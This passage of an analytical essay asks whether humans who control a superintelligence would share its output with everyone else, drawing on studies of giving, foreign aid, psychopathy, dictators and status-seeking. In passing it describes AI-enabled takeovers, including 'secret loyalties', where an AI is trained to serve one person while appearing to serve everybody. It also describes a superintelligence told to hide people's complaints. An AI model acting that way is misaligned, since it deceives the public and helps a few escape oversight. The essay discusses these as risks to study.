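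A much larger body of evidence points the same way on wealth. Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, summarises a meta-analysis of 471 studies with 2.34 million participants. People from higher classes were slightly more helpful than others, and the difference was clearer in what they did than in what they intended. But it appeared only when other people could notice, though few studies tested helping in private. People who hold total power would presumably care less about their reputations than rich people do now, so some of this extra generosity might disappear.

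### What the rich and rich countries give

Outside the laboratory, the very rich as a group give away a small share of their wealth. Forbes, reprinted by Graphic Online, reports that the 400 richest Americans have given $319 billion over their lifetimes, which is 4.6% of their total wealth of $6.6 trillion. The share varies widely between individuals. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World's Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reproduces Forbes estimates that Warren Buffett has given away 32% of his fortune, Jeff Bezos 1.85%, Elon Musk 0.06% and Larry Page, a founder of Google, 0.03%. Fortune reported in February 2026 that MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, had given away 46% of hers.

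Growth makes these differences in giving matter less. The table shows how much growth each rate of giving would require if the controllers held all output and divided what they gave evenly among everyone else.

| If the controllers gave at the rate of | Altruistic share | Growth needed for today's average | Growth needed for ten times the average | Doublings needed for ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
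| MacKenzie Scott | 46% | 2-fold | 22-fold | 4 to 5 |
| Dario Amodei's pledge | 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 7 |
| The 400 richest Americans | 4.6% | 22-fold | 220-fold | 8 |
| American charity, as a share of income | 2% | 50-fold | 500-fold | 9 |
| Rich countries' foreign aid | 0.26% | 390-fold | 3,900-fold | 12 |
| Elon Musk | 0.06% | 1,700-fold | 17,000-fold | 14 |
| Larry Page | 0.03% | 3,300-fold | 33,000-fold | 15 |

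The billionaires' rates compare lifetime gifts with a fortune, but outsiders would need support every year. Forbes's total for gifts by the 400 richest Americans rose by $32 billion in a year, which gives a rough annual rate of 0.5% of their wealth, or 2.7% of the $1.2 trillion by which their wealth grew. Americans in general give about 2.7% of their income too.

Their total gifts rose by about 11% that year while their wealth rose by about 22%, so the lifetime share fell from 5% to 4.6%. The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers* puts the share for the 25 biggest givers at 14%, the lowest since 2021. People may take years to give away sudden gains, so one year is weak evidence. But if gifts always grew about half as fast as wealth, outsiders could tolerate the falling share only if growth was enormous. Gifts would rise about a thousandfold when wealth rose a millionfold, which,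 starting from 4.6%, would give everyone about 46 times today's average income. After hundredfold growth, they would get less than half of today's average.

A bigger difficulty is that only the money that reaches outsiders in general counts towards a. Forbes mentions gifts for environmental preservation, affordable housing, schools and universities, which are good causes, but most of the world's people get nothing from them. A reader who had spent most of a career with charities commented on Astral Codex Ten that wealthy donors are mostly sincere, but that none gives enough money, with few enough conditions, to change the lives of most of the people a charity is trying to help. In that reader's experience, only governments could raise the living standards of whole populations.

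Foreign aid is the closest example of governments giving at little cost to people who have no vote in the matter. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that its donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income. Even if the more than 800 million people living on less than $3 a day had no income at all, bringing them up to that line would take about $880 billion a year, or 1.3% of the donors' income. The real cost would be lower, since they do have some income and a dollar buys more in poor countries. This arithmetic leaves out the difficulty of getting money to people in war zones and badly run states, which a superintelligence might reduce. Still, rich countries have not taken the opportunity to end the worst poverty for around 1% of their income.

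Donor countries also give less when they decide that they have better uses for the money. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the fall, according to IISD, a think tank that follows development policy. The news aggregator Particle News reports that the OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026. Aid pays for medicines, vaccines and food, so cuts this large can be expected to kill people. The cuts saved the donors 0.08% of their income, or eight cents in every hundred dollars.

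Alexander's figure for redistribution by the American government is 25%, about 250 times the roughly 0.1% of national income that Americans spend on foreign aid. Some of that gap reflects a reasonable belief that a government's main duty is to its own citizens. But outsiders would be in the foreigners' position, with no vote and nothing to withhold, so the smaller number is a better guide to how they would fare. Even at 0.26%, outsiders would live lavishly after about twelve doublings of output. But the aid budget depends on political choices that can change within a year, and its small size did not protect it.

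Low giving today is also weak evidence that controllers would be ungenerous. A billionaire who gives little may think that taxes already deal with poverty, plan to give later, or hold money back in case the business needs it. Controllers would have none of these reasons once they were secure. No billionaire today could make everybody comfortable for a millionth of their wealth, so their giving doesn't show whether they would.

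### The $77 that Arnault does not send

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, compares sparing Earth's sunlight to a billionaire's gift in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). A superintelligence would have to leave Earth about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77.18 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77.18 if you ask for it, so great wealth alone is no reason to expect a tiny gift.

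The comparison doesn't show that rich people are ungenerous, because Arnault would have to refuse almost every stranger who asked even if he were very kind. Sending $77.18 to each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost him about $640 billion, nearly four times his fortune. Controllers of a superintelligence would face a different request, because leaving one gap in the collectors would keep daylight for everyone. The equivalent for Arnault would be a single $77 bill that he had to pay for the human race to survive, and it is hard to imagine him refusing.

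The 4.6% that the richest Americans have given away in total is about a hundred million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, and even Page's 0.03% is more than half a million times that share.

But Yudkowsky says that the analogy is narrow and that he isn't denying that Arnault has done good in the world. He was answering people who thought that the size of the solar system would protect humanity even from an AI that didn't care about it. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky's point depends almost entirely on that condition. An AI with no interest in humans is like Arnault considering one of billions of purchases that he could make but has no reason to.

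For human controllers, the comparison mainly shows that the argument needs premise 3. It understates how much wealth changes the behavior of people who already care a little, such as Bostrom and colleagues' planner, who banned factory farming once the ban was cheap.

Refusals to give to a single stranger still matter, because controllers could give away 5% of everything and leave out a people they disliked or never thought about. High total giving wouldn't prevent this, since donors choose whom to help. The formula assumes that the gift is for everyone, but the evidence that people are generous in general is much stronger than the evidence that their generosity would reach everybody.

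### Indifference and attention

The remaining worry is controllers who don't care about outsiders at all. About 36% of people gave nothing in the dictator games. If that were the chance that any one person was indifferent, outsiders ruled by a single person would have about a 36% chance of an indifferent ruler.

A group improves those odds. One reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments argued that "it really only takes one", since a single very rich donor could pay for everybody. If five people each controlled a fifth of the resources and each had an independent 36% chance of being indifferent, the chance that all five were indifferent would be about 0.6%. After millionfold growth, one of them could give everyone ten times today's average income using 0.005% of their share. This argument works only if each member can spend their share without the others' permission and their characters are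 independent. People who take power together usually choose one another, so it matters a great deal whether they would be less kind than average.

For people who care slightly, the obstacle may be attention more than cost. The Dutch millionaires gave generously when somebody had found a poor recipient and asked them to decide. Real philanthropy requires donors to choose causes, check that the money arrives and put up with criticism, and none of that gets much easier as they grow richer. Some have also decided that giving does harm. Musk, whose fortune passed $1 trillion in 2026, is openly sceptical of large-scale giving, according to Fortune (2026), and a Fortune headline that June reported him as saying that Scott's gifts "sadly" make the world a worse place. A person with that view might withhold help even if it cost nothing.

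Defenders of the cheap-kindness argument can reasonably reply that a superintelligence would do the work. Instead of spending a career on philanthropy, a controller could tell it in one sentence to make sure everyone else lives well, and it would find the people, deliver the goods and avoid the side effects that worry sceptics. Billions of people without incomes would also be harder to overlook than a letter from one stranger.

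Even if helping everyone takes only one sentence to the system, a controller has to want to say it. Reposting a letter takes three minutes, yet a fifth of the letters sent to rich households never reached the people they were meant for. If the controllers put off helping, outsiders will be worse off in the meantime, because they will have lost their wages and may be competing with the controllers' industry for land and energy. A controller who finds their pleading unpleasant could also use one sentence to tell the system to hide it. Making help this easy therefore removes most of the problem for controllers who are kind but busy, but none of it for those who don't care.

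### What AI founders have promised

The heads and main owners of AI companies are among the people most likely to control superintelligence, and some of them have promised to give money away. Alexander relied on a pledge that Amodei made through Giving What We Can, which asks people to commit a tenth of their income, although Astral Codex Ten describes the pledge as a tenth of Amodei's wealth. The difference could be large for a founder, whose fortune is mostly shares that produce no income until he sells them.

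The pledge is better evidence of motive than most pledges. Amodei is number 43 on the list, which suggests he signed early, probably before he had a fortune or an AI company whose reputation he needed to protect. People who promise money when they have little are presumably not doing it for publicity.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten wondered what would happen if Amodei broke his promise, or if the wealth went to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or to oligarchs who had promised nothing. Another replied with a line from the letter Altman wrote on joining the Giving Pledge, whose signatories commit to giving away at least half their wealth. He intends to focus on "supporting technology that helps create abundance for people". That may be an excellent use of money today. Under full automation, though, abundance would already exist and outsiders would need a share of it. A donor could fully keep Altman's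 promise without giving them any.

Founders have so far given less than they have promised. Musk, Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg all have a large say in companies that build advanced AI, and they have given away 0.06%, 0.03%, 2.01% and 2.78% of their fortunes respectively, according to Forbes estimates reproduced by ProPakistani. Zuckerberg has signed the Giving Pledge, but he hasn't broken it, because he can fulfil it during his lifetime or in his will. Together the four have given $11.8 billion, or about 0.8% of their combined fortunes. If they ruled jointly and gave everyone else that share of world output, output would have to grow about 1,300-fold before other people's average income reached ten times today's average.

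Donors can also change their minds about who should benefit. According to Fortune, Buffett, the most generous man on that list, broke from a "lifetime" pledge to the Gates Foundation in June 2026, as the scandal over Bill Gates's ties to Jeffrey Epstein deepened. The foundation can look for other donors, but outsiders who lost the controllers' favour would have nobody else to ask.

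## Whether those who win control would be less kind than average

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students, bank customers and householders. Anyone who controlled a superintelligence would have won a contest for it, and people who care less about others may be more likely to win. If they are, the 36% who gave nothing in dictator games is too low an estimate of the chance that a controller would be indifferent.

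### How a contest changes the odds

Suppose 4.5% of the people competing for control are callous, and a callous competitor is k times as likely to win as anyone else. The chance that the winner is callous is then

0.045k / (0.045k + 0.955).

That is 12% if k is 3, 32% if k is 10 and 82% if k is 100.

The 4.5% is an estimate of the share of adults with psychopathic traits, such as a lack of guilt and a readiness to manipulate others. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on cruel and callous personalities, takes it from a meta-analysis of 16 samples with 11,497 people in Western countries. Among managers, executives and some other professionals the rate was 12.9%, which would make k about 3. The rate in the general population was 1.2% on a stricter checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour, so the figures depend heavily on the test.

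The value of k also depends on how somebody takes control. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that a small group could stage a military coup, build its own armed forces, or win an election and then remove the checks on its power. He also worries about "secret loyalties", where the head of an AI project has its systems trained to serve only that person while appearing to serve everybody. A founder whose company pulls far ahead might need only ordinary ambition, but secret loyalties require someone who will deceive colleagues and the public, and a coup may require someone who will kill. Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people reluctant to murder and betray are at a considerable disadvantage where the rule of law has collapsed.

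### What studies of leaders have found

Selection for ruthlessness looks weak in ordinary workplaces. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 studies, according to Medical Xpress (2018), and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only somewhat more likely to become leaders. The link held for men but was largely absent for women. The researchers wrote in the abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, that concern about psychopathic bosses may be overblown, but in a summary on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they wrote that organisations fail to screen out men with such tendencies at all.

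The best evidence against the idea that nasty people rise to power comes from *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020). In two studies of 457 and 214 people, the researchers measured students' personalities, then asked about their power at work roughly 14 years later. Sociable, assertive students had gained more power, but selfish and combative ones had gained no more than anyone else. Their aggression helped them, but their lack of generosity held them back about as much, because they got on badly with coworkers.

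Selfish managers are held back because colleagues can withhold their help, but this might not protect anyone from an AI-assisted takeover, since a selfish controller with a loyal AI workforce would not need colleagues. If aggression still helped people gain power and unkindness no longer held them back, selection for unkind people would be stronger than it was in these studies.

Politics may also select more strongly than office life for "dark" traits, the tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. *What is malevolence?* cites a German study in which candidates for state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point scale of these traits. But candidates and students differ in many other ways. The candidates also answered only six questions about themselves, and clever people with something to hide can easily lie on such a questionnaire.

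### What holding power does to people

Winning might also make a kind person less kind. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. Experimenters had made these people feel powerful for a short time, for instance by asking them to recall having power over someone. On average, this had no significant effect on how much they helped others.

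The average may combine two opposite effects, depending on whether other people can see the helpful act. When they could, feeling powerful made participants kinder by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When nobody could, the estimate was that it made them less kind by about a third of a standard deviation, just short of statistical significance. Both estimates are shaky because they rest on only 10 and 13 results, respectively. The second seems more relevant to controllers, who would have nobody they needed to impress.

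Some famous findings about power have not held up well. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just recalled being powerful were worse at taking another person's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again in person and online, and only their American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, including Galinsky, replied with four experiments in which such effects shrank or reversed when people found it hard to think of a time they had been powerful. That could explain some failures, but an effect this sensitive is little evidence of how decades of absolute rule would change people.

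*Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) tested whether dishonesty is better explained by holding power or by having a domineering personality. In one experiment, 179 employees were told that a total of 14 or more on five virtual dice throws would qualify them for a well-paid extra task. The program always produced 12, so anyone who reported 14 or more was lying, and 35% did. People with power at work lied more often, but they were also more domineering. Controlling for that trait made the effect of power statistically insignificant but shrank it by only about a sixth, so this experiment barely distinguishes the two explanations. Across all five of the paper's studies, with 1,366 people, being domineering predicted dishonesty more consistently than holding power did.

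These findings suggest that who gets control matters more than how control changes them, but nobody in any of these studies had power that others could not take away.

### Rulers who did not need their people's labour

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, explains why most rulers spend money on other people. A ruler stays in office by keeping the support of a "winning coalition", the people whose backing they cannot do without. A ruler with $1 billion to spend who needs 100 generals and officials can give each $10 million. A ruler who needs 10 million voters could give each only $100, so it is better to build roads and hospitals that all of them can use. This is why democracies tend to provide more public services than dictatorships.

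If AI systems collected the taxes and controlled the weapons, a ruler might not need a coalition at all. According to the theory, the ruler would then have no political reason to spend anything on anyone, but could still choose to, because the whole budget would be free for whatever they wanted.

Not needing supporters could make a controller kinder to outsiders. A dictator today who diverted money from the generals to the poor might lose office to a rival who paid the generals more, so some dictators may be meaner than they would like to be. A controller who needed nobody could be kind without risking their power. The theory cannot predict whether they would be, which is the question in premise 3.

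Oil states are the nearest real cases, since oil pays the government whether or not most citizens work.

| Country | Citizens | Foreign workers | Dissidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Live in a generous welfare state with savings of over $300,000 per person | Have the same labour law as citizens | Can campaign freely and vote the government out |
| Qatar | Pay no income tax and get free schooling and healthcare | Make up nearly nine-tenths of residents, with a minimum wage of about $275 a month plus food and housing | A court jailed a poet for life in 2012; the emir pardoned him in 2016 |
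| Saudi Arabia | Pay no income tax, and many have government jobs | Make up about 40% of residents; before 2021 most needed their employer's permission to leave the country | Government agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Mostly poor, even at the height of the oil boom | Police have rounded up and deported migrants from nearby countries | The government has jailed and tortured opponents |

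Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs voters, so its example mainly shows that oil wealth doesn't have to destroy a democracy. Qatar best supports the cheap-kindness argument. Its citizens cannot vote out the emir, and the oil and gas industry needs few of them as workers, yet they are among the most comfortable people in the world. But there are only a few hundred thousand of them, and a Gulf ruler still has some reason to keep his citizens content. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending within weeks. It is hard to tell how much of this generosity is kindness and how much is an attempt to prevent unrest.

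The generosity is also mostly limited to citizens. Foreign workers in Qatar usually earn more than they could at home, but the state pays them for their labour and doesn't treat them as people it has to look after. Even citizens can lose that claim on the state. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it their right to one of the world's most generous welfare systems.

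A believer in cheap kindness can answer that these gifts would have been expensive. Giving each of Qatar's roughly 2.7 million foreign residents another $10,000 a year would take about an eighth of the country's output. Equatorial Guinea is harder to explain this way. Output per person reached about $20,000, so bringing every citizen up to $3 a day would have taken at most about 5% of output, and less in practice because they already had some income. Yet a household survey in 2006 found about three-quarters of them in poverty, and a French court convicted the president's son of embezzlement over his lavish spending on mansions and cars. Even so, 5% of output is a far larger share than the 0.0001% that millionfold growth would allow.

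### Cruelty for its own sake

Indifferent controllers would leave outsiders with nothing, but others might want some outsiders to suffer. Slight malice would be as easy to act on as slight altruism, because a superintelligence could make people miserable with as small a share of resources as it would need to make them comfortable.

Such wishes are not very rare, at least in survey answers. *What is malevolence?* reports a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, nearly 17% of whom agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if somebody they disliked got two. In a German survey in 2021, about 12% leaned towards agreeing that they take revenge for a serious wrong. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, some may have had only one person in mind, and some were probably joking.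 But the essay argues that people have more reason to hide such feelings than to invent them. Revenge may be the more likely motive for controllers, because a struggle for control would leave them with enemies.

But much cruelty has been a means to power. Rulers torture people to get names, and kill to remove rivals and frighten everyone else. Controllers whom nobody could overthrow would gain nothing from this, so the worst behaviour of past dictators may be a poor guide to how they would act, unless they still felt afraid. Althaus and Baumann also list autocrats who did comparatively well by their people, including Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm.

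The reply works less well for rulers who enjoy cruelty. According to Althaus and Baumann, Mao took pleasure in watching torture, and Hitler had a film made of the hanging of the men who tried to kill him in 1944. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, claimed that Hitler watched the film again and again. Hanging the plotters might have deterred others, but rewatching the film would not have. Stalin's worst purge, in 1937 and 1938, came years after he had defeated his main rivals. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may notice cruel traits more readily in leaders who did great harm than in those who did good.

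Cruel people can also have sincere ideals. *What is malevolence?* notes that Stalin repeatedly risked his life for communism and that Hitler avoided meat for moral reasons. A ruler like that might give billions of people good lives and still torment a group he hated. He would satisfy premise 3 on average, but not for that group.

### Ten controllers

The conclusion of the earlier calculation with five controllers holds even if the controllers are much less kind. Suppose ten controllers each hold a tenth of the resources, and each has an independent 30% chance of caring slightly about outsiders. If each can spend their own share freely, the chance that at least one gives is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If only one gives, the gift comes from a tenth of the total, which delays it by a little over three doublings.

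The chance that anyone gives is much lower if the ten members' characters are not independent. Suppose a leader picked the other nine for being like himself, so that half the time each member has a 60% chance of caring and half the time nobody cares. Each member still has a 30% chance of caring on average, but the chance that anyone gives falls to 50%.

The result also depends on who can stop a gift. In the table, members who don't care about outsiders vote against spending shared money on them, and hostile members, who want outsiders to suffer, block any gift.

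| How the ten decide | Chance that outsiders get the gift |
|---|---|
| Each spends a tenth freely | 97% |
| A majority must approve | 5% |
| All ten must approve | 0.0006% |
| Each spends freely, but anyone may veto; 1% of such people are hostile | 88% |
| The same, with 5% hostile | 59% |
| The same, with 17% hostile | 15% |

The majority and unanimity rows are too pessimistic if indifferent members would agree to a gift that took almost none of their resources. The last row is also too pessimistic, because the 17% in the survey wanted to hurt particular people, and few of them would object to everyone having a decent life.

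Removing the veto restores the 97%, but it also lets a hostile member spend a tenth of everything on hurting people. If 5% of such people are hostile, a group of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one. The other nine could stop him, but they might have to threaten or fight someone with a tenth of the world's resources. Controllers who care just enough to help when it takes almost nothing from them might well decide that stopping him isn't worth it.

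## When controllers want others to have less

Even controllers who wish nobody any harm might enjoy being above others. If so, premise 4, that nothing else they want weighs against the gift, could be false however little of their wealth the gift took.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that he meant scarce goods whose supply can't increase much, if at all, without a fall in quality. A richer economy can't make more Rembrandts, for example, and a company that doubles its output still has one chief executive.

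Most of these goods give controllers no reason to keep outsiders poor. Old paintings and fine coastlines are limited, but controllers could take them and still give everyone else a lavish life in other ways. Ten controllers could each fence off a territory the size of France and use less than 4% of the world's land, although the people living there would lose homes that no income could fully replace. Crowds spoil some other goods, such as a quiet beach, but a controller who wants outsiders to stay away from the beach needn't mind how rich they are.

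Rank is the exception, because nobody moves up if everyone's income rises tenfold. Hirsch noticed that people enjoy some things because others lack them, and that some satisfaction comes simply from "being above" others. A controller who values rank can gain it only if they have more or others have less.

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the same book, Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. Once machines had supplied everything else, rank might be the main thing the controllers still wanted. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Norway's statistics office, replies that richer societies need not seek status more, because prices also change. Presumably status gets more expensive when more people can afford to bid for it. But outsiders with no income could not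 bid against the controllers, so higher prices would restrain only the rivalry among the controllers.

### Why a nearly free gift can be unwelcome

Suppose a controller's satisfaction is

log c + a log w + g log(c / w),

where c is the controller's own spending and w is what outsiders have to spend. As before, a is the weight the controller puts on outsiders' welfare, while g here measures how much they enjoy being ahead. Since log(c / w) is log c minus log w, the formula is the same as

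(1 + g) log c + (a − g) log w.

Outsiders' spending therefore has a weight of a − g. If a is larger than g, the controller spends a share (a − g) / (1 + a) of their resources on outsiders. If g is larger, the controller gives outsiders nothing and would prefer them to have as little as possible.

The table shows how this works for a controller whose concern for outsiders, a, is 1%.

| Weight on being ahead (g) | Share the controller gives | Doublings of output before outsiders have ten times today's average |
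|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 11 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 13 |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | 17 |
| 1% or more | Nothing | Never |

A controller's desire to be ahead of others delays the gift by a few doublings if it is weaker than their altruism, but cancels it if it is even slightly stronger. This is a problem for the cheap-kindness argument, which assumes that controllers need only a faint concern for others, because a faint pleasure in being ahead could outweigh that concern.

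Growth doesn't help, because the controller's loss of rank doesn't depend on what the gift costs. If a is 1% and g is 2%, making outsiders ten times richer lowers the controller's satisfaction as much as a 2.2% cut in the controller's own spending would. After millionfold growth, the gift takes only 0.001% of output, but the controller still minds it as much as a 2.2% loss. The controller would even spend up to 2.2% of what they had to stop outsiders from becoming ten times richer by their own efforts.

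Logarithms exaggerate this at the extremes, because they make every halving of outsiders' income equally welcome to such a controller, all the way down to starvation. Few people who enjoy being ahead would want others to starve. But the sign of a − g matters at ordinary living standards too, so it matters how many people care more about being ahead of others than about how others fare.

### Being ahead in a poorer world

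The best-known evidence is a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998. They asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would be poorer but earn more than others.

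Later surveys have found the same preference, though often in fewer people. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France with mostly consistent results. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents chose between €3,000 a month when others received €2,000, and €4,000 when others received €6,000. The study found that 32.8% preferred to be ahead, with a larger share among people who said they often compared themselves with others. Only 25.3% made the equivalent choice about leisure.

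If the formula above described the Germans who chose to be ahead, their g would exceed their a by at least 0.35, and a controller like that would want everyone else destitute. The respondents surely don't feel that way about strangers in general, and their answers have other explanations. In ordinary life, a higher relative income helps people get a flat near a good school, and respondents may have had that in mind although the question held prices constant. That reason wouldn't apply to controllers, who would already own whatever they wanted. Picking an imaginary world where others earn less is also easier than taking money from real people.

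However, the survey's respondents had to give up a quarter of their income to be ahead of others, whereas controllers could stay ahead by doing nothing. Some respondents who refused might have chosen to be ahead if it had cost them nothing.

People also care more about rank in some things than in others. The economist Robin Hanson's post *Mea Culpa*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a 2005 paper by Solnick and Hemenway that found health and safety among the things in which people cared least about rank, with no significant difference between people on high and low incomes. Controllers who care about status might therefore provide medicine and safe streets more readily than mansions.

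### Burning other people's money

Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, so experimenters have also tested whether people will pay to make others poorer. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Each player won or lost money by betting. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet also received extra money, and everyone in the group could see this. Those two then had about £11 on average, and the other two about £6. Players could then pay between 2 and 25 pence per pound to destroy one another's money anonymously, with no financial gain to themselves.

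In the main sessions, 62.5% of the players destroyed some of the other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. The price of destroying money had no clear effect on whether people did it, and it noticeably reduced the amount they destroyed only at 25 pence.

Everyone in that experiment could destroy money at once, so people may have been retaliating in advance. Zizzo dealt with this in *Fear the Evil Eye* by putting only one randomly chosen player's decisions into effect. Almost half the players still destroyed money, removing about 23% of the others' earnings.

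But these players mostly attacked people richer than themselves. They usually destroyed the most money belonging to the richest player, and the poorer players particularly targeted money that came from the unfair bonus. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) ran a similar game with random incomes and interpreted the willingness to pay as a preference for equality. That preference would make people a threat to controllers, but it wouldn't lead a controller to destroy the wealth of outsiders, who have less. Only about 15% of the favoured players who destroyed money in Zizzo and Oswald's game destroyed at least as much of the poorer players' money as of the other favoured player's. One favoured player expected the others to attack and wrote, "So I fried them first", which suggests fear more than a love of rank.

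Other experiments removed the inequality. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) gave two players some money each and let them destroy each other's over several rounds. When random losses hid who was responsible, players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. When the culprit was obvious, the destruction soon stopped. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to fear of retaliation, in a passage quoted by Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016). Controllers would have no such fear. The destruction looks more like the cruelty for its own sake found in some rulers than like a wish for rank, although leaving a rival with less than you have could satisfy both.

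Fewer people destroy others' money when they play only once and have to pay to do it. In *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, 10.46% of 172 people gave up some of their own money to destroy a stranger's. At a rate of about 10%, a group of ten controllers would have a 65% chance of including at least one such person. This matters most if any member can veto the gift.

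Wealth may make people less destructive. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports that players destroy more in Namibia than in Ukraine, and more in the drier parts of Namibia than in the wetter ones. One of the studies it cites used differences in rainfall to show that scarcity was a cause. People who have never experienced scarcity might have little urge to hurt others, so growth could weaken hostility that came from hardship. Growth could not weaken competition for first place in the same way, because there would still be only one first place.

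### An 80-billion-to-one lead

None of these players was already far ahead of everyone else, as the controllers would be. Suppose output grows a thousandfold, every outsider gets ten times today's average income, and ten controllers share the rest. Each controller would then be about 80 billion times richer than an outsider. If the controllers gave outsiders only enough to survive, the gap would be about 17 trillion to one.

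A controller who wanted to be the richest person would be the richest whether or not they made the gift, so that desire gives them no reason to withhold it. The same is true of a controller who wanted a big lead, as long as a lead of some size would satisfy them. The University of Vermont, reporting on a later survey by Solnick, summed up what Americans want as being "just ahead of the Joneses", so many people may be content with a fairly small lead.

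The controller in the formula always wants outsiders to be poorer, because that widens the ratio. But probably few people would get much pleasure from the difference between a ratio of 80 billion and one of 17 trillion, which nobody could feel in daily life. A controller who enjoyed seeing other people live in worse houses would be more of a problem, because they would lose that pleasure if everyone lived lavishly, even if the gap in wealth remained enormous.

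### Comparing themselves with one another

People tend to compare themselves with those close to them in wealth and position. A violinist envies a better violinist in the same orchestra more than she envies a king. In an Astral Codex Ten open thread, Scott Alexander admits that it might grate if a neighbour always had "a 20% bigger moon", even if everyone were rich. Someone who owns a galaxy would probably mind if another controller had two, but hardly notice whether an outsider had a moon.

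If controllers compare themselves only with one another, outsiders' spending no longer enters the status part of the formula and again has its full weight, a. Rivalry still makes the controllers want more for themselves. A controller with a at 1% who cared as much about outdoing rivals as about their own spending would give about 0.5% of their resources instead of 1%, so the gift would reach a given size one doubling of resources later.

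Controllers who want to come first could be less willing to give. If two controllers are equally rich and one gives away 1%, that one falls to second place, so each might refuse to give before the other does, even if both would like to help. They could solve this by agreeing to give the same share, which would keep them level. Some economists make a similar argument for taxing consumption, since a tax that everyone pays can reduce spending on status without changing anyone's rank. The controllers' agreement would work only if each could see that the other was keeping it, and if neither wanted the resources as protection against the other.

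This reply is weakest for a single ruler, who has no near equals. Such a ruler might compare themselves with dead emperors, whom they would have surpassed long ago, or might have only the outsiders left to compare themselves with.

### Being admired for the gift

Giving can also bring status. One Astral Codex Ten reader asked what could be higher status than being "the guy who gave everyone moons". The reader thought this would still be pretty good even if the donor insisted on a big statue of themselves on each moon. Another pointed out that rich Romans competed to pay for games and public buildings.

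If admiration from well-off outsiders has weight h in the formula, outsiders' spending has weight a + h − g. A vain controller with no kindness would then give as long as h was larger than g. So if this reply is right, the controller could still give even when premise 3 fails, provided it wants praise from real people.

*The relative income effect* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and colleagues, 2025) begins with John Stuart Mill's claim that "men do not desire merely to be rich, but richer than other men". It examines whether people want to be richer than others for its own sake, or only because wealth is one way to compare well with them. If they only want to compare well, being the most generous person in history might satisfy them just as much. Alexander similarly notes that Bernie Sanders, Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton each have a kind of status that doesn't depend on wealth.

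Rich Romans gave lower-class citizens money and legal help in return for political support, according to the reader who compared them to controllers. Controllers would not need that support, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. They could also get praise without earning it, by ordering people to praise them or by having the superintelligence hide every complaint. They may not know whether the admiration is real, and may not care. Gratitude also fades, and people born after the giving began might admire the giver little, just as people today rarely think about whoever invented the sewer.

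### Wanting to be served or obeyed

Some controllers may want more from other people than praise. Hirsch borrowed the term "oligarchic wealth" from another economist, Roy Harrod, to describe satisfactions that only a minority can ever have. Tyssedal explains that one of Harrod's examples was a mansion that needs a large staff of servants. Machines could do the cooking and cleaning, but a controller might want humans to do it.

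Having human servants does not require everyone else to be poor. If ten controllers each employed 10,000 people, they would need only one person in every 83,000. Even if other outsiders received ten times today's average income, the controllers could attract plenty of servants by paying a thousand times that much. The total would be about an eighth of today's world output, a trivial amount after millionfold growth.

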